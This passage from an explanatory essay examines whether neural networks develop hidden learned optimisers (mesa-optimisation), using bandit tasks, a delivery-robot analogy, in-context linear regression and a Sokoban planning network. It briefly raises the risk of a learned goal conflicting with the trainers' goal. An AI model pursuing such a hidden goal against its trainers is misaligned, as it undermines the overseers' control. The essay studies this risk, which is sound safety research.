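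*Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* discusses this finding, which a critic there found unsurprising. The networks had been choosing between options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler in front of several slot machines, and any good policy for this task depends on what has happened so far. The critic considered the result almost no evidence that a network's weights contain a search algorithm.

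The delivery robot shows why. Suppose that one of two lifts is out of order each day, and that training has given the robot the rule "use the lift that worked last time, and if it fails, use the other". On a new day it tries the left lift, finds it broken, and uses the right one from then on. Nobody has changed its program, and its later attempts succeed only because it remembers which lift worked.

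Demski made a similar point about weather. A system that has learned rain tends to follow rain will forecast better after one wet day, which is already a little like learning from an example. If the patterns keep changing, a system that forecasts them all begins to resemble a general learning algorithm. Demski found no sharp boundary between a good model of the weather and a general learner. This made him more worried, because he expected larger systems to keep moving towards general learning.

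Sceptics also argue that training rewards efficiency and that search is less efficient than good rules of thumb. A commenter later called this argument ironic, given how much OpenAI's o-series models gain from extra computation while answering. The models' success shows that this extra computation can be worthwhile. It is weaker evidence that training would produce hidden search without developers aiming for it, because developers train these models to reason at length.

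### What has training produced so far?

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimisation mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time, and they discussed no confirmed example. In 2023, researchers argued that transformers, the networks behind most language models, perform linear regression on the examples in their input. Suppose the input pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, and asks what goes with 3. The network has to find a slope *w* for which *wx* is close to *y*. If it starts from *w* = 0 and takes one step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.2, the new slope is

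*w* = 0 + 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2

and it correctly predicts 6. A network that does this is optimising something, but as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) points out, it isn't behaving like an agent. It has nothing to bring about beyond a good fit.

That paper, Taufeeque and colleagues' study of the Sokoban network, goes further and presents the network itself as proof that agentic mesa-optimisers exist, citing its internal planning and a learned estimate of how good each move is. The planning is well supported, but the network's preference for shorter paths is only implicit in how its activity develops. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an explicitly represented objective, so on a strict reading the network may fall just short of it. The network also doesn't show a learned goal conflicting with the trainers' goal, since its plans are for solving the puzzle.

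Engineers now also build optimisation into networks on purpose. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026) cites one such design, MesaNet, which Johannes von Oswald and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference. Their paper's title describes the method as "locally optimal test-time training", meaning that the network fits part of itself to its input while in use. Despite the name, MesaNet's optimiser is not a mesa-optimiser in the original sense, because engineers put it there by hand. It fits numbers to data and does not choose between plans.
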